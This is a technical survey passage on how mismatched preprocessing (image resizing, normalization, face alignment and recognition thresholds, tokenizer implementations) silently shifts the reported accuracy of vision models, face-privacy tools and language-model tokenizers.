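The model trained with Pillow's bilinear filter scored 76.57% with the same filter and 72.09% with OpenCV's nearest-pixel method, a loss of 4.48 points. An engineer is unlikely to choose nearest-pixel resizing for photographs by accident, but switching from Pillow's bilinear filter to OpenCV's is an easier mistake to make because the two have the same name. For this model, that switch lowered the score by 1.23 points, much more than the 0.06 points lost by switching from bilinear to bicubic within Pillow.

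The loss also depended on which resizing method was used in training. The model trained on smooth Pillow images lost 4.48 points on nearest-pixel images, while the model trained on nearest-pixel images lost only 1.27 on smooth ones. This is probably because Pillow's antialiasing removes jagged edges, so the first model had no training on the edges that appeared in deployment, while the second had learned to classify images despite them.

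*SysNoise* concludes that a model usually does best when it is tested with the same resizer it was trained with. The one clear exception in its results is the model listed as trained with OpenCV's bicubic filter, which scored 74.82% with that filter and 76.51% with Pillow's. All six of that model's scores are within 0.16 points of those of the model trained with Pillow's bicubic filter, so the researchers may have trained both models on Pillow images by mistake.

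### Training on a mixture of resizers

The last row of the table shows a remedy that Wang and colleagues call mix training. At each training step, the program picks a resizing function at random and loads images prepared with it. The network therefore trains on both smooth and jagged versions of the photographs, which keeps it from depending on one kind.

The standard deviation fell to 0.27 points, from 2.02 for the model trained with Pillow bilinear, and the worst score rose from 72.09% to 75.79%. Both papers say that the method does not hurt accuracy, which is nearly right. Excluding the doubtful OpenCV bicubic model, the mixture-trained model scored between 0.1 and 0.4 points below a model trained and tested with the same resizer. Training with a single resizer is therefore still better when an engineer can guarantee matching software. Mixture training is better for a model that will run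 on many kinds of devices, because it gives up at most 0.4 points to avoid a loss of 4.

A model trained with Pillow's decoder lost 1.12 points when FFmpeg decoded the test images. Training with a mix of decoders reduced the difference to 0.12. The 1.12-point loss is hard to reconcile with the other results in the 2021 paper, where Pillow and FFmpeg differed by a few hundredths of a point. The two experiments may have used different FFmpeg settings.

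The published tables for mixed training cover only resizers from the training mixture, so they do not show how the model would handle an unfamiliar one. Mixed training also requires control over training, which a developer who downloads a finished model does not have.

Other ways of making models robust did worse. Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to mislead it, reduced the standard deviation across resizers from 1.07 to 0.42 but lowered accuracy by about 19 points. *SysNoise* also tested a method that keeps adjusting the model while it is in use, and ResNet-50's average accuracy loss from resizing differences rose from 0.75 to 4.67 points. The paper suggests that this kind of adjustment does more harm than good because preprocessing differences are too small for it.

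### Preprocessing mistakes in apps

The differences so far are between functions that each do a reasonable job, but deployment code can also prepare the image wrongly. In *ML-EXRAY*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) measured the effects of such mistakes on two Android phones, the Pixel 3 and Pixel 4. They collected typical errors from engineers who ship machine-learning products, then introduced them one at a time into an image-classification app. The app read standard test images from storage instead of the camera, so it differed from the correct version only in the introduced error.

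Using bilinear resizing where training had used area averaging changed top-1 accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Swapping the red and blue channels lowered accuracy by 7 to 19 points. A wrong normalization range lowered it by up to 20 points, and rotating the image by 90 degrees lowered it by 21 to 39. Most of the models were trained on rotated or flipped images, but this did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

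An app with the normalization error can seem to work while giving poor results. Suppose a network expects values from −1 to 1 and the app supplies values from 0 to 1. A black pixel then arrives as 0, which the network learned to treat as mid-gray. The whole picture looks washed out, but the network still recognizes many objects. The developer may also have no way to look up the right range. Qiu and colleagues note that the conversion often happens deep inside the training software, and even the person who trained the model may not know about it.

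The effect of a mismatch depends on the task. For object detection, wrong channel order or normalization lowered the score by up to 4 points, while a different resizing function changed it by only 0.1. Speech models receive a spectrogram, an image-like array of each frequency's strength over time. Its values also need normalizing, and mismatched normalization significantly lowered the accuracy of two models that recognize spoken commands. In a text test, converting film reviews to lower case drastically changed a model's internal values but not its accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones.

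In *MLModelScope* (2020), Dakkak, Li and colleagues made similar measurements on servers. Their group's earlier demonstrations had mostly used single images, but here they ran six classifiers over the entire ImageNet validation set. Reversing the color channels lowered top-1 accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points, which agrees well with the phone results. For example, the first version of ResNet-50 fell from 77.38% to 63.21%.

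Leaving out the central crop caused much smaller losses. Five of the models lost between 1.4 and 2.0 points, and Inception-v3 lost 0.14. The paper's text gives a range of 1.45 to 7.5 points, but its table does not support the higher figure.

The order of operations hardly mattered on average, as the type-conversion test changed top-1 accuracy by at most 0.02 points over the whole dataset. Dakkak and colleagues warn that the order of normalization and conversion to fractions can have a significant effect. It did on one example image, but a large difference on one image is weak evidence about accuracy in general.

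All of these experiments introduced the errors deliberately, so they show how much an error worsens a model's results but not how often developers make it. Some model files include the preprocessing, which leaves the app developer fewer steps to get wrong.

### Evidence from 2026

The classifiers in these studies date from 2014 to 2021. More recent work has looked at current library versions and newer kinds of models.

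Shocher tested whether shrinking an image in steps rather than all at once changes a classifier's prediction. He shrank 50 photographs from 2047 pixels a side to 255, once directly and once in five steps, using the same function throughout. He gave both versions to two small classifiers, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3-Small, and counted how often the predicted label differed between them. A similar sequence occurs when a website shrinks an uploaded photograph and a model's preprocessing shrinks it again.

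| Resizing function | Changed predictions, ResNet-18 (%) | Changed predictions, MobileNetV3-Small (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow Lanczos | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pillow bicubic | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Pillow bilinear | 16.7 | 16.0 |
| OpenCV area | 20.7 | 27.3 |
| OpenCV bicubic | 28.7 | 38.7 |
| scikit-image cubic, antialiased | 34.0 | 44.0 |

The highest figures come from a function that antialiases, so aliasing cannot be the only cause. The function, from the Python image library scikit-image, blurs the image before each reduction, and blurring five times gives a different result from blurring once.

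These percentages measure changed predictions, not lost accuracy. The photographs had no labels, so some of the changes may have been corrections. Shocher also added random noise of the same overall size to the directly resized images, and the noise often changed as many predictions or more. With Pillow bilinear and MobileNetV3-Small, noise changed 37.6% of predictions and the five-step path changed 16.0%. The classifiers were therefore sensitive to small changes in general, not especially to resizing. The test also compares each function only with itself, so it does not show how often Pillow and OpenCV lead to different labels.

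Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, add another source of variation because many of them divide an image differently depending on its size. An image just below a threshold might become two tiles, and one just above it four. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement the visual configuration and tests what happens at the thresholds, using pairs of images that differ by one pixel in height or width. The extra pixel switches the configuration in some pairs but not in nearby control pairs.

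Across seven models and four question-answering benchmarks, answers switched between correct and incorrect more often when the configuration changed than in the control pairs, by an average of 5.59 percentage points. The average excess was 3.84 points for general questions about photographs and 7.32 for questions about documents. The excess was above zero in 27 of the 28 model-benchmark combinations, although some individual estimates are imprecise because two of the models had only 22 to 95 image pairs per benchmark.

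Changing an image's size by one pixel also slightly changes its pixel values. To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues kept the image fixed and switched only the configuration in four of the models. Switching the configuration changed whether an answer was correct 3.56 to 7.93 percentage points more often than altering the image with the configuration fixed. In 59.3% of 300 errors caused by a configuration switch, the model could still read the right answer in the image when told what to read.

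This variation occurs within one pipeline, where the same preprocessing code handles both images as its developers intended, so it is not a silent difference between libraries. Differences between libraries could still cause it. If a 600 by 400 photograph is resized so that its shorter side is 299 pixels, its longer side should be 448.5 pixels. One program might round that up to 449 and another down to 448, which would give the kind of pair used in this experiment. Lin and colleagues did not test that case.

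Detectors of AI-generated images can depend even more on how the images are prepared. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports results as AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image, so guessing would score 0.5. On fakes from a generator called BigGAN, one detector scored 0.911 when the software first resized every image to 512 pixels, but 0.528 when the images kept their original size. The two procedures are openly different, but if a paper publishes a score without stating the procedure, readers can't tell which one it used.

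### Typical losses and worst cases

For a medium-sized or large classifier, replacing one common resizing function with another usually lowers accuracy by about one percentage point or less. That can still matter when engineers choose between models. EfficientNet-B4 is 1.4 points more accurate than the next smaller version but needs more than twice the computation. In *SysNoise*, the worst resizing method lowered accuracy by 0.93 points, about two thirds of that advantage.

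A small loss of accuracy may also be harder to find than a large one. A developer who tests an app on labelled images will notice a 14-point drop, but could easily blame a one-point drop on something else, such as converting the model to its phone format. Qiu and colleagues found that this conversion, even without quantization, could lower accuracy by 1 or 2 points because the arithmetic differs slightly.

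Average accuracy can also understate how many individual predictions change. If a new resizer causes 3 images in 100 to be newly misclassified and corrects 2 others, accuracy falls by one percentage point, but five predictions change. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) found this kind of instability when several phone models photographed the same pictures on a screen, and concluded that accuracy measures it poorly. According to *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026), 14 to 17% of the images in those experiments got conflicting classifications. The phones' cameras and compression contributed to these conflicts, so the figure does not measure library differences alone.

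The worst cases mainly involve small models and edge devices, which run models locally instead of on a server. Edge devices usually need small models because they have little memory. They also support less software. Wang and colleagues note that an edge device may not support Pillow and that developers sometimes cannot make its replacement match. Many hardware decoders also output compact video formats instead of red, green and blue. A server operator can often remove a mismatch by installing the training library, but the maker of a small device may have to retrain the model.

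*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested models trained on hospital ultrasound images on images from a low-cost handheld probe. When the software squeezed each image directly into the required shape, the models underestimated head circumference in every case, by an average of 49.45 millimeters. Letterboxing, which keeps the image's proportions and fills the empty space with padding, reduced the average error to 16.59 millimeters with the same models and images. Even the best preprocessing left a 6.9-fold gap between the two devices, so most of the difficulty came from other differences between them.

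## Face-privacy scores measured on unrealistic inputs

Face-privacy tools make small changes to a photograph so that recognition systems no longer match it to the person it shows. People can use them before posting pictures online. Some papers report success rates above 90%. *Protego* (2025) reports that its tool cut the share of a person's photographs retrievable by face search from 71.68% to 18.09%.

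The changes that face-privacy tools make to a photograph work through exact pixel values, so preprocessing can affect them much more than it affects an ordinary photograph. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) found that most published tests prepare images differently from the systems the tools are meant to defeat.

### How a system decides that two faces match

A typical recognition system detects the face and locates five landmarks on it, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. It then aligns the picture by rotating, scaling and shifting it so that the landmarks are at fixed positions. After alignment, it crops the face to a small square, which a neural network converts into a list of numbers. The system compares two faces by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 for identical lists and near 0 for unrelated ones.

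If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system reports a match. Engineers choose the threshold by comparing photographs of different people and deciding how many false matches they can tolerate. For example, 500 photographs, each of a different person, form 124,750 pairs. For a false-accept rate of 1%, the threshold is the similarity that about 1,247 of those pairs exceed.

Face-privacy tests usually use this 1% rate. The 2025 digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, allow at most one false match in 10,000 for authentication. Meeting that stricter limit requires a higher threshold, which makes a match easier to avoid.

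*DiffAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes two goals for protecting a photograph, dodging and impersonation. Dodging succeeds when the protected photograph's similarity to the person's own photograph falls below the threshold, and impersonation succeeds when its similarity to a chosen other person rises above it.

### What thirteen published tests measured

Published scores for the same tool can differ widely. Sun and colleagues tested a tool called AMT-GAN on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and found that it succeeded 76.96% of the time against a recognition network called IRSE50. *Adv-CPG* (Wang, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) reports 53.26% for the same tool, portrait collection, network and nominal thresholds. Neither paper documents a choice that explains the gap. The two tests also divided the photographs and target people differently, so preprocessing may not be the only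 cause.

Parlayıcı and colleagues examined how thirteen methods prepare images for testing, mostly by reading the released code. Three methods had no released test script, so for those they used the attack code or the paper. The code that Salar and colleagues released is inconsistent even within one project, since it crops the face when it tests impersonation but uses the whole image when it tests dodging. The table lists the methods roughly in order of publication.

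| Method | What the network receives in the test | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | detected and aligned face | its own |
| Adv-Makeup | whole image, from a dataset aligned beforehand | earliest known use |
| AMT-GAN | detected box | copied |
| CLIP2Protect | detected box | copied |
| DiffAM | whole image | copied |
| Adv-Diffusion | whole image | copied |
| GIFT | whole image (from attack code) | copied |
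| Adv-CPG | not documented | copied |
| TCA² | whole image (from attack code) | copied |
| Salar and colleagues | detected box (impersonation) | copied |
| DiffPrivate | whole image | its own |
| DiffProtect | whole image | copied |
| Protego | detected box | none |

Only TIP-IM, one of the two oldest methods, aligns the face during the test. Resizing the whole photograph keeps the background and leaves the face wherever it was in the frame. Parlayıcı and colleagues know of no deployed system that works this way. Cropping to a box around the face is more realistic, but it does not bring the eyes and mouth to fixed positions.

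CLIP2Protect has another mismatch, because its code scores the cropped face but saves the uncropped picture as the protected photograph. A recognition system given the saved file would therefore compute a different tensor from the one used for the published score.

### The same files in a realistic pipeline

Parlayıcı and colleagues scored the same protected photographs in two pipelines. One resized the whole photograph, and the other detected, aligned and cropped the face. They calibrated a separate threshold for each pipeline and averaged dodging success over four recognition networks. They tested each network on photographs that the attack had prepared using only the other three.

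| Protection method | Whole photograph (%) | Aligned face (%) | Change before rounding (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.8 | 24.4 | −30.5 |
| Uniform-budget attack | 89.7 | 72.5 | −17.2 |
| Budget-allocating attack | 92.9 | 86.0 | −6.9 |
| TIP-IM | 17.8 | 42.9 | +25.2 |

MI-FGSM, a general-purpose attack from 2018, lost 56% of its measured protection. The budget-allocating attack, which the same researchers developed earlier and which concentrates its changes on the face, lost 7%.

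TIP-IM protected better when faces were aligned, as the researchers had predicted before the test, because its developers had designed it for aligned faces. In a comparison with three general-purpose attacks, TIP-IM came last by 42.4 points in the whole-image test but third in the aligned pipeline, even though it had a lower limit on pixel changes. As with image generators, preprocessing can change which method looks better.

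The drops in attack success were larger on three newer recognition networks. MI-FGSM's average success fell from 40.9% to 1.9%, and the budget-allocating attack's average fell from 75.5% to 35.1%.

The aligned pipeline also came closer to the results against commercial services. In a test on 99 photographs, MI-FGSM scored 72.0% with whole photographs, 13.0% with aligned faces and 13.1% against the service Face++. Both pipelines overestimated the budget-allocating attack's success against Amazon Rekognition. It scored 18% there, compared with 100% in the laboratory with whole photographs and 72% with aligned faces. Some of these gaps may come from the services' unknown networks.

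The main tests compare each protected photograph with its own unprotected original, which a real system usually would not have. When the researchers used other photographs of the same people instead, MI-FGSM still lost 27.5 points.

Success rates can hide the size of the effect, because a method that almost never works has little to lose. When MI-FGSM could change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, its success started at 3.2% and fell by 2.7 points. With 16 steps it fell by 22.2 points. With 32 steps it started at 96.3% and fell by only 5.2. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also compare the similarities directly:

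Δcos = cos(whole photograph) − cos(aligned face)

Each cosine measures how similar the protected photograph is to its original in that pipeline. A negative Δcos means the two are more alike after alignment, so the whole-image test overstated the protection. Over the same range of pixel changes, Δcos stayed between −0.028 and −0.037. The formula contains no threshold, so a badly chosen threshold cannot affect Δcos.

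### Why the sampling grid matters more than the crop

To find the cause of the loss, the researchers went from one pipeline to the other in steps. Cropping, which discards every change outside the face, lowered MI-FGSM's score by 4.7 points and the budget-allocating attack's by 0.4. Resampling onto the aligned grid lowered them by 26.6 and 9.5 points, and rotation by at most 1.5. The protection also shifted the detected landmarks slightly, and the resulting misalignment raised the scores by 1.8 and 3.8 points. The exact amounts depend on the order of the steps, but resampling clearly had the largest effect.

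The test photographs are 256 pixels wide, and three of the four networks take images 112 pixels wide. For these networks, the whole-image pipeline samples the photograph about once every 2.3 pixels. The aligned pipeline takes 112 samples across a region about 199 pixels wide, or one every 1.8 pixels, so it samples different pixels and makes the face about 1.28 times larger.

The researchers tested position separately from scale by moving every sampling position by half an output pixel, or about 1.14 pixels of the photograph, while keeping the scale and crop the same. MI-FGSM's success rate fell from 66.0% to 10.5% against the network IR152, from 47.5% to 3.0% against IRSE50, and from 57.5% to 5.5% against MobileFace. The budget-allocating attack lost at most 3.5 percentage points against any network.

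MI-FGSM mostly adds fine detail, which is sampled differently when the sampling positions shift, as in the row of eight pixels that turned from white to black. The budget-allocating attack mostly adds broader patterns, which a slightly shifted grid still picks up. It does lose protection when the scale changes. Its success against IR152 fell from 95.3% at the matching scale to 71.0% when the scale differed by a factor of 1.28.

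The fourth network, FaceNet, lost only 11 points in the half-pixel test. It takes 160-pixel images, so its grid already differed from the one the attack used. When the researchers forced FaceNet onto the 112-pixel grid, MI-FGSM's loss between the two pipelines rose from 9.5 to 28.5 points. Some of the success that published tests report against unfamiliar networks therefore comes from a shared sampling grid.

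In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025), Croft, Du and colleagues had earlier varied the face detector and the resizing method. When the attack and the recognition system used different detectors, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to as little as 22%. Different crops are a likely cause, but in the one comparison Croft and colleagues analyzed, the overlap between crops explained only about 15% of the variation. Changing the resizing method on the recognition side made little difference.

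This agrees with the later results, in which the sampled region and its scale mattered most. Croft and colleagues left out alignment, a step that brings the crops from different detectors to nearly the same position. With alignment, MI-FGSM scored about 24 to 25% with either of two detectors.

Parlayıcı and colleagues also found that optimizing the protection for the realistic pipeline recovers much of the loss.

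### Thresholds copied from earlier code

Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four thresholds, one for each network. The earliest copy that Parlayıcı and colleagues could date is in Adv-Makeup's code from July 2021. The code of seven later methods contains the same numbers to six decimal places, and none of the papers explains where they came from. The researchers compared these thresholds with ones they calibrated on 500 unprotected photographs.

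| Network | Inherited threshold | Calibrated, aligned | Calibrated, whole image | False accepts at inherited threshold, aligned (%) | False accepts at inherited threshold, whole image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41 | 2.32 |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82 | 3.67 |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04 | 2.38 |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79 | 5.36 |

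The inherited thresholds fit aligned faces fairly well, but on whole photographs they allow 2.3 to 5.4% false accepts instead of the nominal 1%. Photographs of different people often share backgrounds and framing, which raises their similarity, so whole photographs need a higher threshold.

Earlier results show signs of the same problem. In impersonation tests in both *Adv-CPG* and the work of Sun and colleagues, MobileFace matched about 13% of unprotected CelebA-HQ portraits to the target person. Those tests used only a few targets, so the matches may reflect a target who happens to resemble many people. But Parlayıcı and colleagues also found a false-accept rate of 8.9% for MobileFace on whole CelebA-HQ images, using pairs labeled as different people in the dataset.

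A threshold that is too low understates the success of dodging and overstates the success of impersonation. Suppose MobileFace gives a protected photograph a similarity of 0.35 to its original. This is a match at the inherited threshold of 0.302, so dodging fails, but at the calibrated threshold of 0.402 it is not a match and dodging succeeds. If 0.35 is instead the similarity to a target person, impersonation succeeds at the inherited threshold and fails at the calibrated one.

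For dodging, the inherited thresholds therefore understated both the success rate on whole photographs and its drop in the aligned pipeline. MI-FGSM's success rate dropped by 19.3 points with the inherited thresholds and 30.5 with the calibrated ones. For impersonation, calibration lowered AMT-GAN's success rate on whole photographs from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%.

With calibrated thresholds, neither AMT-GAN nor DiffAM clearly lost impersonation success in the aligned pipeline. AMT-GAN's change was too small to distinguish from zero, and DiffAM gained 8.1 points. The evidence that whole-image tests overstate protection therefore comes from dodging, although many published headline scores are for impersonation. The DiffAM result is uncertain because the researchers' run scored far below the published 75.79%, and they could explain only a small part of the gap.

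### Resizing and normalization in the researchers' own tests

Parlayıcı and colleagues also made a resizing mistake. The protected copies of CelebA-HQ were 256 pixels wide and the originals were 1024, so to measure what the protection had changed, they had to shrink the originals with the same filter the protection software had used.

They could identify that filter because the attack limited every pixel change to 16/255. With bilinear resizing, the largest measured change was exactly 16/255. With bicubic resizing, the filter itself added further differences, so the largest change was 53/255 and 598 of 600 photographs exceeded the limit.

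This check showed that the researchers had first run some measurements with the wrong filter. The error changed Δcos by at most 0.0009, because both pipelines used the same reference image and most of the error canceled. But a paper reporting the size of the perturbation would have overstated it more than threefold.

The researchers also compared normalizations, running their tests once with each network's published normalization and once with the one in the released test code. The choice changed individual networks' scores by up to 25 points, but these changes mostly canceled out in the average. MI-FGSM's average loss was 30.5 points with the published normalization and 25.6 with the test code's.

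The researchers had also used the wrong normalization when making the MI-FGSM photographs, giving FaceNet inputs normalized with the ImageNet values instead of its own. When they remade the attack with the correct preprocessing on a smaller sample, the average loss of protection fell from 30.5 to 21.8 points, or from 56% to 36% of the measured protection. The finding that protection drops is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much it drops.

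### A difference between pipelines more than between libraries

Most of the loss comes from a mismatch between the test and deployed pipelines, not from differences in how two libraries perform the same step. The researchers checked this by replacing their own aligned pipeline with the one in InsightFace, a face-recognition library. On three networks, switching from whole photographs to aligned faces lowered dodging success by 38 to 55 points, while switching between the two alignment implementations changed it by at most 0.7 points. That difference rose to as much as 3.6 points for photographs optimized for the aligned pipeline.

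On one network, dodging success was 10.0% for photographs cropped to a detected face box, 20.0% for aligned faces and 74.7% for whole photographs. The researchers had expected the box-crop score to fall between the other two. When they applied that network's aligned-face threshold to box crops, the false accept rate was 8.86%. Four of the thirteen methods use box crops in their tests.

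## Tokenizers that should agree and do not

Researchers can count tokenizer mismatches exactly because two token lists are either identical or not. One comparison found about one mismatch in 75 million texts, while another found mismatches in more than a quarter of requests. Both can be right because the tests exposed different kinds of error.

### What the vocabulary leaves open

To turn text into tokens, a program needs the model's vocabulary, merge rules, splitting rules, a Unicode normalization setting, a list of special tokens, and a table that classifies characters as letters, digits and so on. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which loads many openly released language models, stores most of this in a file called tokenizer.json. A program that reads only the vocabulary and merge rules from that file has to supply the rest itself.

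The splitting rules vary between model families. *TokTier* (Zhang and Cao, 2026), a paper on a tokenizer of the same name, compares several of them. Alibaba's Qwen3 treats every digit as a separate piece, while Meta's Llama 3.1 groups up to three, so Llama's tokenizer encodes "2026" as "202" and "6". A program that combined Llama's vocabulary with Qwen3's rule would produce four tokens instead of two, all valid entries in the vocabulary.

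In 2024, llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, had this kind of error. Its file format recorded the general type of tokenizer but not its splitting rule, so the program split text for Llama 3 with a rule meant for other models. The developers fixed this by adding the rule's name to the format. The conversion program now encodes a test text with the original tokenizer, looks up the result in a list of known rules and stops with an error if it finds no match. Older files still load, but with a warning about degraded output.

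A wrong split does not always change the tokens. If no merge rule joins characters across the disputed boundary, both programs produce the same tokens. Zhang and Cao found that their own software could split text wrongly, joining two pieces that should have stayed separate. A six-character input was enough to reproduce the fault, but comparing final tokens did not reliably reveal it.

Special tokens can also go missing. The tokenizer file for Qwen3.5-0.8B declares 26 of them, and a separate configuration file declares seven more. A program that reads only the first file breaks the other seven into ordinary pieces of text. llama.cpp prints a warning when it finds the opposite error, the doubled beginning marker described earlier.

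Programs that process several texts together fill up the shorter ones with a padding token, which training code ignores. According to ModelCloud.ai's *Toke(n)icer* (2025), a package that corrects tokenizer settings when a model loads, many models wrongly use their end-of-text token for padding. Training code may then ignore real endings too, so the model learns from fewer examples of where to stop.

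### A line break that became its own token

The high mismatch rate comes from software that reuses tokens from earlier requests. A coding agent resends the whole conversation to a language model with each request, adding a little new text at the end, so encoding it from the beginning takes longer as the conversation grows. The cloud company Crusoe's tokenizer, fastokens, saves time by keeping the earlier tokens and encoding only the rest.

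Zhang and Cao tested this in a later paper, *Delta Tokenizer* (2026). They replayed 279 requests in their original order through fastokens 0.1.2, an optional tokenizer for the inference engine SGLang, and compared the tokens with those from the reference, Hugging Face's tokenizer. The tokens differed in 78 requests (28%).

In one session, a request ended with the variable name prev_host_state, a line break and six spaces. The next request added 401 characters, starting with another line break and fourteen spaces. The two programs encoded the boundary between the old and new text as follows.

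| Token position | Reference | fastokens |
|---|---|---|
| 9,020 | "_state" | "_state" |
| 9,021 | line break, 6 spaces, line break | line break |
| 9,022 | 13 spaces | 6 spaces, line break |
| 9,023 | space and "for" | 13 spaces |
| 9,024 | space and "method" | space and "for" |

The model's splitting rule groups spaces and line breaks into one piece, up to the last line break in the run. In the earlier request, the run was a line break followed by six spaces, so the line break was one piece and the spaces were another. The next request added a second line break after the spaces, so all eight characters belonged in one piece, for which the vocabulary has a single token.

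fastokens produced the output one would expect if it had kept the first line break as a finished token and begun encoding after it. Ordinary words can cause the same problem. If one request ends with "pipe" and the next begins with "line", the full text contains "pipeline", which may be a single token. A program that reuses old tokens therefore has to check how far back the new text changes them. Zhang and Cao report that fastokens did not do this.

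The error persisted because every later request contained the same run of whitespace, and fastokens reused the tokens it had stored for that run. In this session, its output matched the reference for the first 16 requests and differed for the next six. A newly started copy of fastokens returned the correct tokens for the first of those six requests in all 20 attempts.

All 78 faulty requests came from five of the nine sessions (30, 16, 15, 9 and 8 requests). Once a session differed from the reference, every later request in it differed at the same position. So 28% is the share of requests that contained an error, and far fewer introduced a new one.

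Both token lists decode to the same text, so a user reading the conversation would see nothing wrong. The faulty lists were one or two tokens longer. In SGLang's own reports, the prompt's token count differed from the reference in 15 of 24 plain-text test runs. It matched in all six runs that used the chat interface, probably because a chat template separates messages with a special token, which keeps the whitespace on either side from joining.

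The replay compared only tokens, so it does not show whether the extra tokens made the model's answers worse. Answers would have been harder to compare. Zhang and Cao sent the same prompt twice to another model, gpt-oss-120b, and got a different answer in one of three repeats, even though the engine was set to choose the most likely token each time.

A mismatch can also waste computation. Inference engines save the model's intermediate results for text they have processed and look them up by token. If a second server encodes the conversation from scratch, its tokens differ from the faulty list starting at position 9,021, so it cannot reuse the results saved for that list from there on.

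In their first paper, Zhang and Cao also report that a widely used production tokenizer diverged from the reference in 39 of 40 sampled sessions. They do not name it, so it may or may not be fastokens. The tokenizer returned different tokens for the same text if it had already encoded at least the first 4,096 characters of that text. The wrong output had the same number of tokens as the correct one, so comparing token counts would have missed the error.

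Crusoe has since changed how fastokens reuses earlier work. The documentation for *fastokens 0.3.0* describes a prefix cache that is off by default and restricts where reused text can end. Crusoe reports in *fastokens v2 accelerating inference and training time* that it validated its results bit for bit against the reference tokenizer.

NVIDIA's *fastokens tokenizer*, a guide for users of its serving software, recommends comparing fastokens' token IDs with the default tokenizer's on representative prompts before adopting fastokens for a new model. Testing prompts individually would not have exposed the line-break error. When Zhang and Cao encoded each of 50 prompts once, all the token counts matched. The comparison also needs to include successive requests from the same conversation, sent in order to one running copy of the program.

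### One mismatch in 75 million

Gigatoken, an open-source tokenizer built for speed, rarely disagrees with the Hugging Face reference. For *TokTier*, Zhang and Cao encoded about 3.8 billion web documents under eleven tokenizers, once with Gigatoken 0.9.0 and once with the reference, and found 558 mismatches in 41.8 billion comparisons. All 554 of the mismatches they saved involved characters that the two programs treated differently because the programs used different versions of Unicode.

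Each Unicode version adds characters and assigns them types. When a new version adds a letter, a program with that version's character table treats it as a letter and keeps the word whole, while a program with an older table has no entry for it and may split the word there. Normalization also depends on the version, because a program can only convert characters in its table.

The errors occurred because Gigatoken used newer Unicode data than the reference. A tokenizer has to reproduce the tokens a model was trained on, so updating its Unicode data can make it less accurate. When Zhang and Cao rebuilt Gigatoken with the reference's Unicode data, all 41.8 billion results matched, which is much stronger evidence for the cause than the saved cases alone.

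The researchers had made the opposite mistake in their own software. Three of its components used character tables from Unicode 15.0, while the reference used 16.0, and the tables differed on about 9,700 characters. Sixty million checks on artificial text missed the problem because the program that generated the text used the older tables and never produced the affected characters. The researchers found the problem through two hours of testing on real web text.

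The error rates for Gigatoken and fastokens differ by a factor of about 20 million, but the two programs were tested differently. In the Gigatoken test, each document was separate, so an error in one did not affect the next. In the fastokens test, each request contained the one before it, so a single error could be counted thirty times.

The web test would also have missed the fastokens error. Zhang and Cao report that fastokens matched the reference when it encoded whole texts. Its error appeared only when whitespace continued from one request into the next, which can easily happen in indented code, whereas Gigatoken's errors required rare characters.

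Neither rate predicts how often a particular user will see errors. If a program has the wrong Unicode tables, a person writing in a script with recently added letters could get a mismatch in every document. Someone who sends only single, unrelated prompts to fastokens might never encounter the line-break error.

### Cutting a long text into chunks

Some tokenizers save time by cutting a long text into chunks and encoding them in parallel, but joining the chunks can introduce errors. LoPT, a method published in 2026, lets neighboring chunks overlap and joins them where their tokens cover the same characters. Its code is not public, so Zhang and Cao wrote their own version from the paper.

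In tests on CLongEval, a collection of long Chinese texts, it returned wrong tokens in 30 of 21,789 cases, or about one in 700, with the tokenizers for Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss. It made no errors with three other tokenizers.

The errors came from characters that take up several bytes. In one document, a chunk ended with a character stored as the bytes 229, 145 and 189. The tokenizer encoded all three bytes as one token in the chunk, but in the full text it put the first two in one token and combined the third with the next character. The three-byte and two-byte tokens had the same reported position in the text, so the method treated them as equal, and the joined list contained the byte 189 twice.

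The faulty list had the correct length but one wrong token. Decoding it produced a stray replacement symbol between the two characters. Comparing token IDs as well as positions removed every error. The LoPT paper reports perfect accuracy on this collection, so its original code may already compare both.

Normalization creates another risk when a program cuts text. Qwen3's tokenizer turns a certain Devanagari letter into a base letter followed by a mark. If a slash comes next, the splitting rule puts the mark and the slash in one piece, so cutting the text between the letter and the slash would separate characters that belong in the same piece. When Zhang and Cao disabled their software's check for such cases, it gave wrong results for 2,115 of 100,000 deliberately difficult texts.

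### Fast and slow tokenizers

Until recently, Transformers often provided two tokenizers for the same model. The "slow" one ran in Python, sometimes with Google's SentencePiece library, and the "fast" one ran in Rust. They were supposed to return the same tokens.

A developer fine-tuning TildeOPEN-30B, a multilingual model, discovered that its slow and fast tokenizers disagreed. The model had been trained with the slow tokenizer, but the developer was using the fast one, and the token for an empty byte kept appearing between almost every pair of other tokens. Hugging Face's own serving program at the time also used the fast tokenizer, whichever one a model had been trained with.

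The developer then wrote a short script, ran it overnight on 6,014 language models from Hugging Face's site and described the results in a post there. The developer found 968 models, each with more than 500 downloads, whose two tokenizers produced different tokens. Models with mismatched tokenizers accounted for roughly 10% of downloads. In some of the worst cases, a chat-template marker that should have been one token became three.

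The developer said that this was not rigorous research. The 10% is a share of downloads, so a few popular models can change it a lot, and automated systems may download the same model many times. The post does not list the test texts, so some mismatches may involve unusual characters that most users never encounter. A mismatch also does not show which tokenizer is wrong for the model. If the model's creators trained it with the fast tokenizer, people who use that tokenizer are not affected by the mismatch.

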